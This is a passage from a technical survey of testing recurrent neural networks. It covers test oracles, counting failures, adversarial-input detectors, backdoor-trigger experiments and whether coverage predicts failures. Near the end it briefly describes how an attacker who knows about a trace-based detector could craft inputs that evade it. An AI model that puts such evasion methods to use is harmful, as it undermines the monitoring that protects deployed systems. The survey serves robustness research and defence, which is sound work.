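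Before giving up on a condition, a tester can check whether any training input meets it. If one does, the condition can be met, and that input is a good new seed. If none does, the tester can restart the search from several seeds and record the smallest distance each run reaches. Distances that are still falling suggest more time would help. If every run stops at a similar distance, the condition may be impossible to meet, or the permitted changes may be too restrictive.

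## Deciding which generated inputs are failures

The seed's label comes with the dataset, but nobody has labelled the altered copies, and a search can produce 10,000 of them. Software testers call this lack of a known correct answer the oracle problem. An ordinary program can reject some bad input, as when a square-root function raises an error on a negative number, but a neural network accepts anything of the right shape. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car and still returns the name of an animal.

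A generated input has no label, so the recurrent-network tools use the seed's answer instead. This assumes that a small enough change, or the right kind of change, does not alter the correct output.

### A distance limit around the seed

testRNN's main rule limits how far a test may be from a labelled sample. Huang and colleagues count a test $x'$ as adversarial if it lies within a radius $r$ of a sample $x$ and the network classifies the two differently:

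$$\|x-x'\|_2\le r\quad\text{and}\quad\varphi(x)\neq\varphi(x')$$

Here $\varphi$ is the network's answer, and the distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The radius is meant to be small enough that a person could not tell apart two inputs within that distance of each other. For film reviews, $r$ is roughly the share of words that the edits change.

The rule compares the network's label for a seed with its label for an altered copy, so it works properly only if the seed's label is right. The review network mislabels 13.8% of its test data. If one of these inputs is the seed, an altered copy that gets the correct label counts as a failure. The remedy is to use only seeds that the network labels correctly, as *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) does with image classifiers.

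Distance also doesn't reliably show whether a change alters an image's meaning. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Drawing a ten-pixel white stroke on a black part of a 28 × 28 image can turn a 1 into a 7, and changes the image by a Euclidean distance of √10, or about 3.2. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.15 changes it by 4.2 but leaves the digit the same. A limit between these values would accept the image whose digit changed and reject the brightened one. Vekariya and colleagues drop strict distance limits for this kind of reason and use changes such as fog, rain and motion blur, which can alter every pixel but resemble what a camera might record.

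The published distances for testRNN do not fit its own limits:

| Network | Radius | Average change, random | Average change, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.01 | 1.180 | 1.497 |
| Film reviews | 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| Videos | 0.1 | 1.031 | 1.251 |

These averages are supposed to describe adversarial inputs, which by definition lie within the radius. Elsewhere in the paper, the average for testRNN's adversarial digits is 0.006, which would fit. Huang and colleagues never reconcile the two sets of units. Guo and colleagues copied figures of 1.051 and 4.028 from an earlier version of the testRNN paper and label them as Euclidean distances. If the larger figures are Euclidean, a distance of 1.180 corresponds to a typical change of 0.042 per pixel, or about 11 of 255 grey levels, which leaves a digit grainy but readable. A Euclidean radius of 0.01 would allow about six pixels to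 change by one grey level each, and random noise would almost never stay inside it. The 0.01 is therefore probably on another scale, but the paper doesn't give a conversion, so readers can't reproduce the limit from the text alone.

### Comparing with the seed or the parent

testRNN's printed algorithm has a second problem. It measures the new input's distance from the original seed, but it compares the new output with that of the parent, the input that the tool has just altered. The parent may itself be an altered copy. The written definition, by contrast, compares the test with a labelled sample.

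Suppose the seed is a positive review, every copy is still clearly positive, and all of them are within the distance limit:

| Input | Network's label | Real failure? | Printed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, made from the seed | Negative | Yes | Counts it |
| Second copy, made from the first | Negative | Yes | Misses it |
| Another second copy, made from the first | Positive | No | Counts it |

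Such cases would be common, because testRNN prioritizes inputs that have already caused errors. The mistake may be only in the printed version, not in the tool. Anyone who reimplements the algorithm should compare the new output with the seed's known label, which also avoids the problem of misclassified seeds.

### Changes that should preserve meaning

Tests of the molecule network need no distance limit because testRNN's rewritten strings always describe the same molecule, so the correct prediction stays the same however different the strings look. Testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. It states how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, without testers having to know the correct output for either. It can reveal inconsistent predictions, but it misses errors where the network gives the same wrong prediction for both strings.

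Even in this case, a tester must decide how large a difference counts as a failure, because the network predicts a number and two strings will rarely produce exactly the same one. Huang and colleagues define adversarial inputs by classification alone, but this network has no classes. They counted 812 of 2,000 randomly rewritten strings as adversarial, so they presumably required some minimum difference, which they don't state. A tester could start by counting only differences larger than the network's typical error on test data, which is about 0.63.

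Edits to text, such as testRNN's swaps and deletions, are much less reliable at preserving meaning. Swapping two words turns "good, not bad" into "bad, not good". *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of deleting "not" from "I do not like the movie", which makes the sentence positive. Replacing words with synonyms can fail too. In a question about leaving a phone plugged in, one tool in the study changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted".

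A false alarm occurs when the edit changes the true label and the network follows the change correctly. With $gt$ for the true label and $F$ for the network's answer, a false alarm on an edited text $\hat{x}$ satisfies:

$$gt(\hat{x})\neq gt(x)\quad\text{and}\quad F(\hat{x})=gt(\hat{x})$$

The oracle can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real failure, though this gets less attention. If the network still classifies "I do like the movie" as negative, it is wrong, but the oracle passes it because the classification matches the seed's.

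Huang, He and colleagues asked people to judge texts from four word-replacement tools, and found that 44% were false alarms and 85% either changed the meaning or read unnaturally. These figures don't apply directly to testRNN, which uses different edits and whose film reviews can run to hundreds of words, so one deleted word matters less. But random deletion lacks even the limited checks that three of the four tools had on their edits.

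The tool AEON scores each edited text for similarity and naturalness. It compares the few words around each edit separately, because one changed word barely affects a similarity score for the whole text. Its average precision at finding edits that changed the meaning was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. This is good enough to decide which texts a person should check first, but not to make human checking unnecessary.

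### Speech and other sequences

The number of failures DeepCruiser reports depends on its threshold for the word or character error rate, and Du and colleagues don't publish that threshold. They acknowledge that unclear recordings can cause false positives, and they checked the 100 seed recordings by hand for quality. This check doesn't show whether a listener can still understand the altered copies.

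Word error rate also treats all words as equally important. If a speaker says "turn the lights off" and the network outputs "turn the lights on", the rate is 1/4, which passes at a threshold of 0.3. If the speaker says "I'm going to the shop" and the network outputs "I am going to the shop", the rate is 2/5, which fails although the meaning is identical. A tester can fix the second problem by expanding contractions before scoring. For voice commands, a better test is whether the transcript triggers the right action.

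Guo and colleagues note that no standard exists for recognising adversarial inputs when the output is a sequence, so they use a broader rule in RNN-Test. They check whether performance falls, as measured by word error rate, BLEU (a score for overlap with a reference text) or perplexity. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words of a text, so lower is better. For speech and spelling correction, an input counts as adversarial if it reduces performance by any amount.

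Counting any worsening of the transcript as a failure sets the threshold too low. On DeepSpeech, random noise succeeded under this rule for 40.67% of recordings, even though the average word error rate improved from 5.50 to 5.35 on the paper's scale and BLEU rose from 0.796 to 0.800. Small changes to a recording make the transcript slightly better or worse, and the rule counts only the cases where it gets worse.

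A rise in perplexity does not by itself show that the model failed, because a more unusual text should have a higher perplexity. When RNN-Test changed "black Monday" to "black $", perplexity rose from 259.67 to 513.91, but a perfect language model would also have assigned the new phrase a lower probability. If the last word of a six-word sentence becomes 1,000 times less likely and nothing else changes, perplexity is multiplied by $1000^{1/6}$, or about 3.2, even if the model has made no error.

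On the same language model, replacing random words raised average perplexity from 150.46 to 229.97, while RNN-Test with hidden-state guidance raised it to 285.13. Random replacement therefore achieved about 59% of RNN-Test's increase without any search. The spelling corrector suits this oracle better because the correct sentence stays the same when the tester adds a typing error.

### Valid and natural inputs

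Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. Validity is different from realism, since a heavily edited picture of a dog may look unreal but still be recognisable. A valid input can also have a different label from the original, as when a 1 is altered until it becomes a 7.

One study tested five image generators on three tasks, using two automated validators and 220 human assessors to judge the images. The validators use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the validators reject images with a large reconstruction error. By this standard, 84% of the generated images were valid, though some had lost their original label. The validators agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time. They had trouble with complex images and with simple, readable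 ones that looked unlike the training data.

To improve on earlier validators, *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several measures with active learning, in which a person labels selected examples, and reports much better results than with single measures. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) criticizes many studies for still looking for failures without adequately considering the quality of the generated data. These validators are for images, so a tester of recurrent networks for text or speech can't simply reuse them. Validators can also conflict with coverage guidance, because one that rejects whatever is rare in the training data may throw out the valid but unusual inputs that boundary coverage is meant to find.

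Huang and colleagues want failures to be natural as well as valid, meaning close to the data the network will process in use. They distinguish debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from operational testing, which uses typical inputs to estimate reliability. Coverage-guided testing is debug testing, but they argue that the failures it finds should still matter in operation. If one in 1,000 user inputs falls in one faulty region and one in 10 million falls in another, repairing the first region prevents 10,000 times as many failures as repairing the second.

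The argument is sound for ordinary use, but an input's distance from its seed is weak evidence of how often it will occur. A specific pattern of pixel noise can be very close to a real image and never appear in practice, while blurred photographs are further away and common. Riccio and Tonella therefore consider pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. Frequency matters much less in security because an attacker can choose a rare input.

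### What to count

The simplest measure, the number of failing inputs, can be badly inflated because one fragile seed can produce hundreds of near-identical failures. Huang and colleagues therefore also report "unique" adversarial samples, meaning failures from distinct seeds. In one digit experiment, 226 failing images came from 18 seeds.

Adversary rates can also have different denominators. On digit networks, Guo and colleagues report a rate of 69.6% for RNN-Test and 3.15% for testRNN. RNN-Test made one test case for each of 500 seeds, so its rate is the share of seeds that produced a failure. The testRNN rate is the share of 2,000 test cases that failed, and a seed could supply several of them. These rates therefore don't show that RNN-Test is 22 times better at finding failures.

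A low count of failing seeds may reflect seeds that the fuzzer neglected rather than a robust network, since a seed that is never altered cannot fail. On image classifiers, Vekariya and colleagues found that the share of available seeds leading to at least one failure was 6.99% with TensorFuzz's selection strategy, 64.61% with DeepHunter's, and 77.58% with their own, which spreads attempts more evenly. Giving every seed the same number of attempts makes the counts comparable.

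A developer most wants to know how many distinct causes the failures have. Fifty failing reviews from fifty seeds may all fail because the network ignores "not". Vekariya and colleagues provide indirect evidence that shared causes are common. Retraining on some generated failures raised accuracy on other generated images by an average of 77.53 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues measure the variety of failures around a seed by comparing the directions of the changes made to it. Their score is −1 if all changes point the same way and approaches 0 as they spread out. testRNN scored about −0.28 on digits, compared with −0.60 and −0.56 for a gradient attack. But unguided random noise has an expected score close to −0.3 on mostly black images, because noise can only raise the value of a black pixel, so any two noisy copies share part of their direction. The score reflects how the tool changed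 the image and is weak evidence of why the network failed.

### Checking a sample by hand

No automatic rule settles all of this, so a tester should check some of the reported failures before publishing a count:

1. Discard failures from seeds that the network got wrong to begin with.
2. Draw 100 of the remaining failing seeds at random and take one random failure from each. Add 50 inputs that passed, to look for missed failures.
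3. Mix them and show each altered input to two people, without the seed or the network's answer. Ask for a label or transcript, and allow "can't tell".
4. Compare their answers with the network's. If they agree with each other and the network differs, the failure is real. If the network matches them, it is a false alarm. Record "can't tell" and disagreements separately.
5. Show the seed alongside each real failure, and ask whether the altered version could plausibly occur in use.
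6. Report the shares with their uncertainty. If 44 of the 100 are false alarms, the true share among failing seeds is probably between 34% and 54%.
7. Group the real failures by the type of edit and the kind of mistake. If most false alarms come from one edit, such as random deletion, remove it and run the search again.

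## What the tests show about a sequence model

Once a tester has removed the false alarms, the remaining failures can show where in a sequence the network goes wrong and how far the error spreads. Researchers have also used the internal values recorded for coverage to find the steps where a network reacts most, compare models, look for hidden triggers and flag suspicious inputs while a system is running.

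### How far an error spreads

Guo and colleagues print example failures from their spelling corrector, speech recogniser and language model. The corrector normally changed "oocean" to "ocean" in a sentence about swimming. When RNN-Test replaced the second "o" with a "K", the corrector wrote "cocean" instead, but the rest of the sentence stayed correct. In another sentence, RNN-Test changed "like" to "ltke", and the corrector wrote "istle" instead of "is like". The edit seems to have affected the word before it too, which is possible because the corrector reads each sentence in both directions. This second sentence was a poor seed because the corrector had left "yur" uncorrected even before the edit.

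The speech recogniser transcribed one recording as "the shop as closed on mondays". After RNN-Test added faint noise, the transcript became "the shop as close tan monas". If the speaker said "is" rather than "as", the word error rate rose from 1/6 to 4/6. Only the last three words changed, either because the second half of the recording is more fragile or because the noise may be stronger there. A tester could add the noise to one word at a time to find out which part is more fragile.

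Guo and colleagues consider the noise imperceptible, but they report no listening test. They acknowledge that adversarial recordings often stop working when someone plays them through a speaker, so the example is evidence that the model fails on an audio file, but not necessarily on speech that reaches a microphone.

Changing one word can affect everything the language model generates next. Given a text ending in "black Monday", the model continued with "economy goes forward on behalf of". When a dollar sign replaced "Monday", it continued with "soviets appear reluctant toward nov. a.m.". Neither continuation makes much sense, so the example shows that the output is sensitive to one word, but not that the change made it worse.

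Two methods changed the same word. One replaced it with "co.", which raised perplexity from 259.67 to 376.46 but left the printed continuation unchanged. The other used "due", which raised perplexity less, to 357.38, but changed the continuation. A tester who cares about the generated text should therefore compare the texts instead of relying on perplexity.

These examples illustrate kinds of failure but don't measure how common each kind is. Guo and colleagues chose them from small test sets of 25 sentences for the language model, 160 for the corrector and 20 recordings for the recogniser.

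### Which steps the network reacts to

Huang and colleagues ran 2,000 tests each on their digit network and their film-review network. Besides coverage percentages, they report how many tests met each condition. These counts show how each network reacts from the first step to the last.

The digit network reads each image from top to bottom. Its hidden state changed little over the blank rows at the top, a lot when it reached the rows containing the digit, and less again towards the bottom of the digit. Huang and colleagues conclude that the network has usually settled on an answer by then, and that the top half of an image is usually enough to classify it.

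The counts alone don't support such a strong conclusion. Step-wise coverage counts only large changes, but a small change near the end could still switch the answer between two close candidates. The profile also covers only one of the network's two LSTM layers. Measuring accuracy with the bottom half of each image blanked out would test the conclusion directly, but Huang and colleagues do not report doing this.

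The film-review network had no such pattern. Its counts rose gradually over the 500 steps, probably because most reviews are too short to fill the early steps, which hold padding instead. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at the last 50 steps, which contained real words in all 2,000 reviews. In those steps, tests met the conditions at seemingly random positions, which fits the fact that strong words appear at different places in different reviews.

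A tester can correct for padding by dividing each count by the number of tests that have real input at that step:

$$r_t=\frac{\text{tests that meet the condition at step } t}{\text{tests with real input at step } t}$$

Suppose 20 tests meet the condition at step 100 and 300 meet it at step 480. If 100 reviews reach back to step 100 and 2,000 reach back to step 480, the rates are 20% and 15%, so the network reacts slightly more often at the earlier step despite the lower count. For text, grouping the reactions by word is more useful than grouping them by step. For example, "horrible" might cause a large change in 75% of its appearances and "movie" in 2%, a pattern that counts by step would not show.

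A strong reaction is not a fault in itself, since a film-review network ought to react to "horrible". To find fragile steps, a tester can compare the hidden states for a seed $x$ and its altered copy $x'$:

$$d_t=\|h_t(x)-h_t(x')\|_2$$

If replacing one word changes the network's state by 0, 0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 at successive words, the network is recovering from the edit. Changes of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6 mean the effect is growing as the network reads on. If the edit inserts or deletes a word, the tester has to line up the remaining words before comparing their states.

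### Comparing two models at equal coverage

Huang and colleagues also use coverage to decide when to stop testing. They trained two models for each of four tasks and generated tests until both models in a pair had the same temporal coverage. They then compared the adversary rate and the number of distinct seeds that led to failures, and preferred the model with lower values on both:

| Task | Model | Tests | Adversary rate | Failing seeds | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
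|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 5,958 | 0.060 | 176 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Digits | 2 | 3,570 | 0.075 | 184 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1 | 5,841 | 0.039 | 138 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 1,575 | 0.047 | 68 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Molecules | 1 | 2,936 | 0.371 | 191 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Molecules | 2 | 6,727 | 0.010 | 44 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Videos | 1 | 6,352 | 0.420 | 182 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
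| Videos | 2 | 6,100 | 0.250 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The molecule models differ most. The first failed about 1,090 tests and the second about 67, even though the second had more than twice as many tests. A larger suite gives a model more chances to fail, so the gap in failing seeds would be larger if the suites were equal in size.

On the film reviews, model 1 has a lower adversary rate and model 2 has fewer failing seeds, but model 1 also had 3.7 times as many tests. The difference between rates of 3.9% and 4.7% could be due to chance, even if every test were independent, so the table doesn't show which model is better. The video comparison is clearer because the test suites are almost the same size and the second model does better on both measures.

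Two test suites with the same temporal coverage may not be equally thorough. Both film-review suites reached 75% temporal coverage, but one had 94% boundary coverage and the other 62%. testRNN also scales its measurements to each model's training range, so the same percentage can represent different behaviour in different models.

A low adversary rate also doesn't imply good ordinary accuracy. A model that predicted the same value for every molecule would have an adversary rate of zero. Huang and colleagues don't report the ordinary accuracy of the models in this comparison, so the second molecule model may be more robust without being more useful.

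It would be fairer to run the same altered inputs on both models, with the same number of copies from each seed. The alterations should be random, or an equal mixture of those generated against each model, because a search aimed at one model will tend to find that model's weaknesses. The tester can then count the seeds on which only one model fails. If only model A fails on 30 seeds and only model B fails on 12, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the comparison doesn't depend on a coverage target.

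### Looking for a hidden trigger

A backdoor is behaviour an attacker plants during training. The network works normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary test data rarely reveals a backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger.

Huang and colleagues trained two digit classifiers, one clean and one with a backdoor. On normal images, the clean network was 99.1% accurate and the backdoored network 98.7%. On images with the trigger, the backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen digit every time, while the clean network gave it 9.5% of the time. That is roughly the rate one would expect if the clean network ignored the trigger and about a tenth of the images showed that digit.

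For three digits, they measured the coverage of the training images, then added either clean test images or images with the trigger. The clean images did not change the backdoored network's coverage. The trigger images did:

| Digit | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 → 0.39 | 0.18 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.27 → 0.29 |

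On the clean network, trigger images had no more effect than normal test images. This makes it less likely that bright pixels in an unusual place were enough to raise coverage in the backdoored network.

The increases are small, though. The boundary and step-wise figures are consistent with a total of 28 conditions, one for each row of the image, so the rise is from five conditions to seven for digit 0 and by one condition each for digits 6 and 9. With only one network of each kind, it's hard to know how much these figures would vary between training runs.

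The rise in coverage may also have little to do with backdoors. A trigger makes the network treat a picture of a 0 as another digit, and images from several classes produce more coverage than images from one. A useful control would add pictures of 0 that the network misclassifies for other reasons. If they raised coverage by the same amount, the experiment would have detected misclassification rather than a trigger.

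Huang and colleagues say the experiment confirms only that their criteria are sensitive to trigger inputs when the network has a backdoor. They think accurate detection would need criteria that include knowledge about backdoors. In practice, the tester wouldn't have the trigger images. Newly covered conditions can't be taken as a sign of a backdoor either, because testRNN's targeted search met every step-wise condition on an ordinary digit network.

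### Detecting adversarial inputs from their traces

Du and colleagues use traces to check individual inputs while the network is in use. Their detector compares an input with reference inputs that should produce the same answer. If the input really contains what the network recognised, the traces should be similar. For speech, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the recording and note the transcript.
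2. Give the transcript to a text-to-speech program, which produces a clear reading of the same words.
3. Run the network on the new reading and compute the similarity of the two traces, using the share of abstract states or transitions they have in common.
4. Give the similarity to a simple classifier, trained on normal and adversarial examples, which decides whether the recording is suspicious.

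Suppose an attacker alters a recording of "this book is about science" so that the recogniser outputs an unrelated command. The synthetic voice reads out that command, and the trace of that reading should differ from the trace of the altered recording. For digit images, which need no synthesis, Du and colleagues compare each new image with 50 training images of the predicted digit and average the similarities.

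Du and colleagues used 1,100 normal and 1,100 adversarial recordings for the speech detector. Each attack forced the recogniser to output one of 11 commands. They trained the detector on eight of these commands and tested it on the other three, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing particular transcripts. But the adversarial recordings for training and testing came from the same 100 seeds. For the digit detectors, they used 9,000 normal images and 9,000 adversarial ones from each of three gradient-based attacks.

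The table in Du and colleagues' paper reports an area under the ROC curve of 89% for speech and 97% for images. This is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The paper's summary describes these figures as the percentage of adversarial inputs detected, but that percentage depends on how many false alarms the user accepts. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a speech detector with an area of 89% would catch only about 54% of attacks when 5% of normal inputs set it off. At 97%, it would catch about 83%.

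False alarms would be a serious problem if attacks were rare. If one in every 1,000 recordings were adversarial, that speech detector would catch about 54 of the 100 attacks among 100,000 recordings and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

The two headline figures are also the best of 26 settings (13 grids with two similarity measures each). Du and colleagues do not describe using separate data to choose the setting, so the figures are probably optimistic. For speech, transition similarity gave exactly 50% on eight of the 13 grids. A likely reason is that a human recording and a synthetic one share no transitions on a fine grid, so every input gets a similarity of zero and the classifier cannot tell them apart.

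Smaller changes to a transcript would be harder to detect. When an attacker forces a recogniser to output an unrelated command, the recording and the synthetic reading differ greatly. If the attacker changes only "off" to "on", most of the sentence stays the same, and most of the trace may still match.

Du and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. Their attacks were designed to change the network's answer, but not to keep the trace normal. An attacker with access to the network could also generate the reference reading, then search for a recording that produces the wrong transcript while keeping its hidden states close to those of the reference. The grid has no useful gradient, but the attacker could minimize the distance between the hidden states before the grid is applied. The published results don't show whether such an attack would succeed or whether it would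 need louder noise.

State models can also help predict ordinary mistakes. Golshanrad and Faghih use the states extracted from a network to estimate the probability that its answer to a new input is wrong. On MNIST and a set of spoken commands, they report an area under the curve above 80%. These estimates would help identify doubtful inputs to send to a person, even if they offered no protection against a determined attacker.

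### Choosing inputs to label

A tester who has many real inputs but can label only a few can also use internal states to choose which ones to label. Selection methods for recurrent networks rank unlabelled inputs by how the state changes as the network reads them, or by the length and direction of the state vector at each step. Unlike a fuzzer, these methods don't generate new inputs.

A short state vector can be a sign of uncertainty because the output layer turns the state into a score for each class. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 0, which softmax converts into probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the state vector were half as long and the output layer added no constants, the scores would be 1 and 0, and the probabilities 73% and 27%. The vector's direction helps to avoid duplicates. If 20 uncertain reviews produce almost the same sequence of directions, labelling all 20 will probably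 reveal less than labelling a few and moving on to different reviews.

The selected inputs can't be used to estimate the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the network gets 60 of 200 selected reviews wrong, its error rate on all reviews is probably far below 30%, because the method selects difficult cases. The tester needs a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

### Retraining on the failures

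The usual way to repair a network is to add failing inputs to its training data. Guo and colleagues did this with their language model, adding 82.5 KB of adversarial text to a 5.1 MB training set, an increase of 1.6%. They trained with and without the extra text five times. Average perplexity on the test data was 117.53 without it and 102.75 with it, a reduction of 12.6%.

Perplexity fell much less on the validation data, from 122.44 to 121.02, or 1.2%. The validation and test sets both contain ordinary text that the model should not have trained on, so a tenfold difference in improvement needs an explanation. Guo and colleagues made the adversarial inputs for their main experiments from test sentences, but they don't state where the retraining inputs came from. The validation figure is the safer estimate because the retraining inputs may also have come from the test data. If they did, the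 model trained on near-copies of the sentences used to judge it, since RNN-Test changes only one word in each.

Some of that smaller gain may come from avoiding overfitting, which is when a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Without the adversarial text, validation perplexity was 121.41 at epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and rose to 122.44 by epoch 12. Stopping there at epoch 6 would have achieved about 70% of the improvement without adversarial text. Guo and colleagues don't compare their method with adding text that contains random word changes, which might reduce overfitting just as well.

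Adding altered text to a language model's training data can also teach it to reproduce the alterations. The model learns by predicting each next word, so a training sentence containing "black $" trains it to predict a dollar sign after "black". A spelling corrector avoids this problem because the developer can pair the altered sentence with the correct one.

Guo and colleagues interpret the lower perplexity as greater robustness, but they didn't attack the retrained model again. Robustness to one search method also may not carry over to another. Huang and colleagues cite work on feedforward networks in which training on failures found by either coverage-guided tests or a gradient attack did not necessarily protect against the other.

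To check a repair, a developer can retrain the network on failures found from half the seeds, then run new searches from the other half. At least one search should use a method that was not used in the retraining. The developer should also measure accuracy on untouched data, since a network can become more stable by losing sensitivity to information required for accurate predictions.

Another approach is to look for the training examples that caused the mistake. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if the developer removed a given training example. *RNNRepair* (2021), which describes a model-based repair method, points out that most such techniques were designed for feedforward networks and work poorly on recurrent ones, because the training signal fades over long sequences. It also argues that developers need to study the effect of individual segments of a sequence.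 If a speech recogniser gets one word wrong in a recording, the useful training examples are those that affected how it handles that word, and they may have nothing in common with the rest of the recording.

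## Whether higher coverage finds more vulnerabilities

A tester who reports 95% coverage usually wants readers to conclude that few failures remain. That conclusion depends on how coverage and failures are related, and researchers have made three separate claims about this:

- Adversarial inputs raise coverage more than harmless inputs do.
- A search guided by coverage finds more failures than an unguided search with the same budget.
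- If two test suites are the same size, the one with higher coverage exposes more failures.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, adversarial inputs might often reach rare states even if the network handles most inputs in those states correctly. A guided search might also find more failures because it alters its inputs more heavily, not because it increases coverage.

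### Do adversarial inputs raise coverage?

To find out with DeepStellar, Du and colleagues began with 100 recordings that DeepSpeech 0.1.1 transcribed perfectly. They added either 1,100 adversarial recordings, which made the recogniser output one of 11 chosen commands, or 1,100 recordings with slight changes in speed, volume, frequency or background noise. The slightly altered recordings serve as a control, since almost any extra input can raise coverage:

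| Grid $(k,m)$ | Criterion | 100 seeds | With altered recordings | With adversarial recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,10) | Basic state | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| (3,10) | Basic transition | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| (6,10) | Basic state | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| (6,10) | Basic transition | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| (6,20) | Basic state | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| (6,20) | Basic transition | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
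| (6,20) | Weighted transition | 5.1% | 9.1% | 6.2% |

Du and colleagues conclude that all their criteria are sensitive to erroneous behaviour. Their results on the (6,10) grid support this for state and transition coverage. Adversarial recordings raised state coverage by 21.7 percentage points on that grid, while altered recordings raised it by 12.3. But on the (3,10) grid the altered recordings raised state coverage slightly more, and on the (6,20) grid they raised weighted transition coverage by 4.0 points, compared with 1.1 for the adversarial ones. With those settings, a rise in coverage is not evidence that a tester has found a failure.

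The control has two flaws, which bias the comparison in opposite directions. The recogniser transcribes some of the altered recordings incorrectly, which makes the two groups more alike than they should be. The adversarial recordings, however, make the recogniser output sentences that none of the seeds contain, and new sentences probably take the network through new states whether or not the transcript is correct. Adding 1,100 clean recordings of other sentences would show how much of the increase in coverage comes from new words rather than from errors.

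Du and colleagues left out the control of slightly altered images for the digit networks because the network classified them all correctly. That would have made these images a cleaner control than the recordings. Adding 10,000 adversarial images to 100 seeds raised the LSTM's state coverage on the (3,10) grid from 54.6% to 81.8%, and its transition coverage from 15.1% to 60.3%. Random testing from the same seeds later reached 86.2% and 73.9%, so adversarial images are not necessary for an increase this large. But the random run may have used far more than 10,000 images, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of image adds more coverage. On the coarse (2,5) grid, the 10,000 adversarial images covered no additional states among those seen in training.

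For DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues made 10,000 altered recordings from 100 seed recordings that each had a word error rate of zero. They plotted the error rate of each altered recording against the similarity between its abstract states and those of its seed. Recordings with more errors tended to have less similar states. Du and colleagues call this correlation strong but don't give a coefficient. They made a similar comparison with DeepStellar on the same version of DeepSpeech, where the rank correlation was moderate, at −0.52 on the (3,10) grid and −0.51 on the (3,20) grid.

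The strength of the alteration could explain much of this correlation. Louder noise moves the hidden states further from the seed's and also makes the words harder to recognise. A tester could separate the two effects by checking whether, among recordings with equally loud noise, those with more unusual states have more errors. Also, a recording that differs greatly from its own seed may add no coverage, because another seed may already have reached the same states.

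Du and colleagues also found that the recordings DeepCruiser generated had a higher average error rate when it used finer grids. They attribute this to the wider range of states the recordings reached. But a finer grid also adds more altered recordings to the queue, so more of the later tests may have been altered several times, and the accumulated distortion alone could raise the error rate.

With testRNN, Huang and colleagues instead added harmless altered inputs until coverage had almost stopped rising, then added adversarial inputs, and coverage rose again. On film reviews, temporal coverage was nearly flat before the switch and climbed steeply afterwards. This is more convincing than the digit experiment with DeepStellar, because further harmless inputs would probably have added little coverage. The evidence would be stronger if Huang and colleagues had also reversed the order. If harmless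 inputs raised coverage after adversarial ones had stopped doing so, the original result would show only that the two groups differ.

Even a clear difference in coverage between adversarial and harmless inputs may be of little use in a search. Suppose 200 of 10,000 altered inputs are adversarial, and 80% of the adversarial inputs reach a new state, compared with 40% of the harmless ones. Then 160 adversarial and 3,920 harmless inputs reach new states. A tester who keeps only these inputs raises the adversarial share from 2% to just 3.9%. The difference in coverage can also be much smaller, as Ren and colleagues found on transformers.

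### Does guidance find more failures than random changes?

The most direct comparison comes from testRNN's runs with random changes alone and with targeted mutation, which produced equal numbers of tests. Each cell gives the random result first:

| Network | Tests | Failing tests | Increase in failing tests | Failing seeds | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 226 → 244 | 8% | 18 → 32 | 0.57 → 1.00 |
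| Film reviews | 10,000 | 308 → 367 | 19% | 88 → 97 | 0.84 → 1.00 |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 812 → 834 | 3% | 190 → 194 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
| Videos | 10,000 | 3,613 → 4,201 | 16% | 112 → 156 | 0.82 → 1.00 |

Targeted mutation did better on both counts for every network, so guidance probably helped a little, but failures rose much less than coverage. On digits, boundary coverage rose by 43 percentage points, but the search found only 18 more failures in 10,000 tests. Each failing seed in the random run produced about 13 failures on average, so one or two more fragile seeds could account for the whole difference. The rise in failing seeds from 18 to 32 is more meaningful.

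Among the failures, the average change to the input was larger with targeted mutation than with random changes, by 27% on digits and 21% on videos. Larger changes tend to cause more failures, with or without guidance. The film reviews are better evidence because targeted mutation found 59 more failures there with smaller changes.

Test suites of equal size may also take different amounts of computation to build. In testRNN's printed algorithm, a targeted search can run the network on hundreds of candidates before adding one to the suite, whereas a random change takes one run. If Huang and colleagues counted only the inputs that joined the suite, the targeted search was allowed many more runs. A random search with the same number of runs might have found as many failures or more.

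The comparison with 100,000 digit tests suggests that the benefit of higher coverage can almost disappear in a long search. Unlike random changes, targeted mutation met every condition on testRNN's three criteria, but its suite contained only 3% more failures than the random suite (1,830 versus 1,778).

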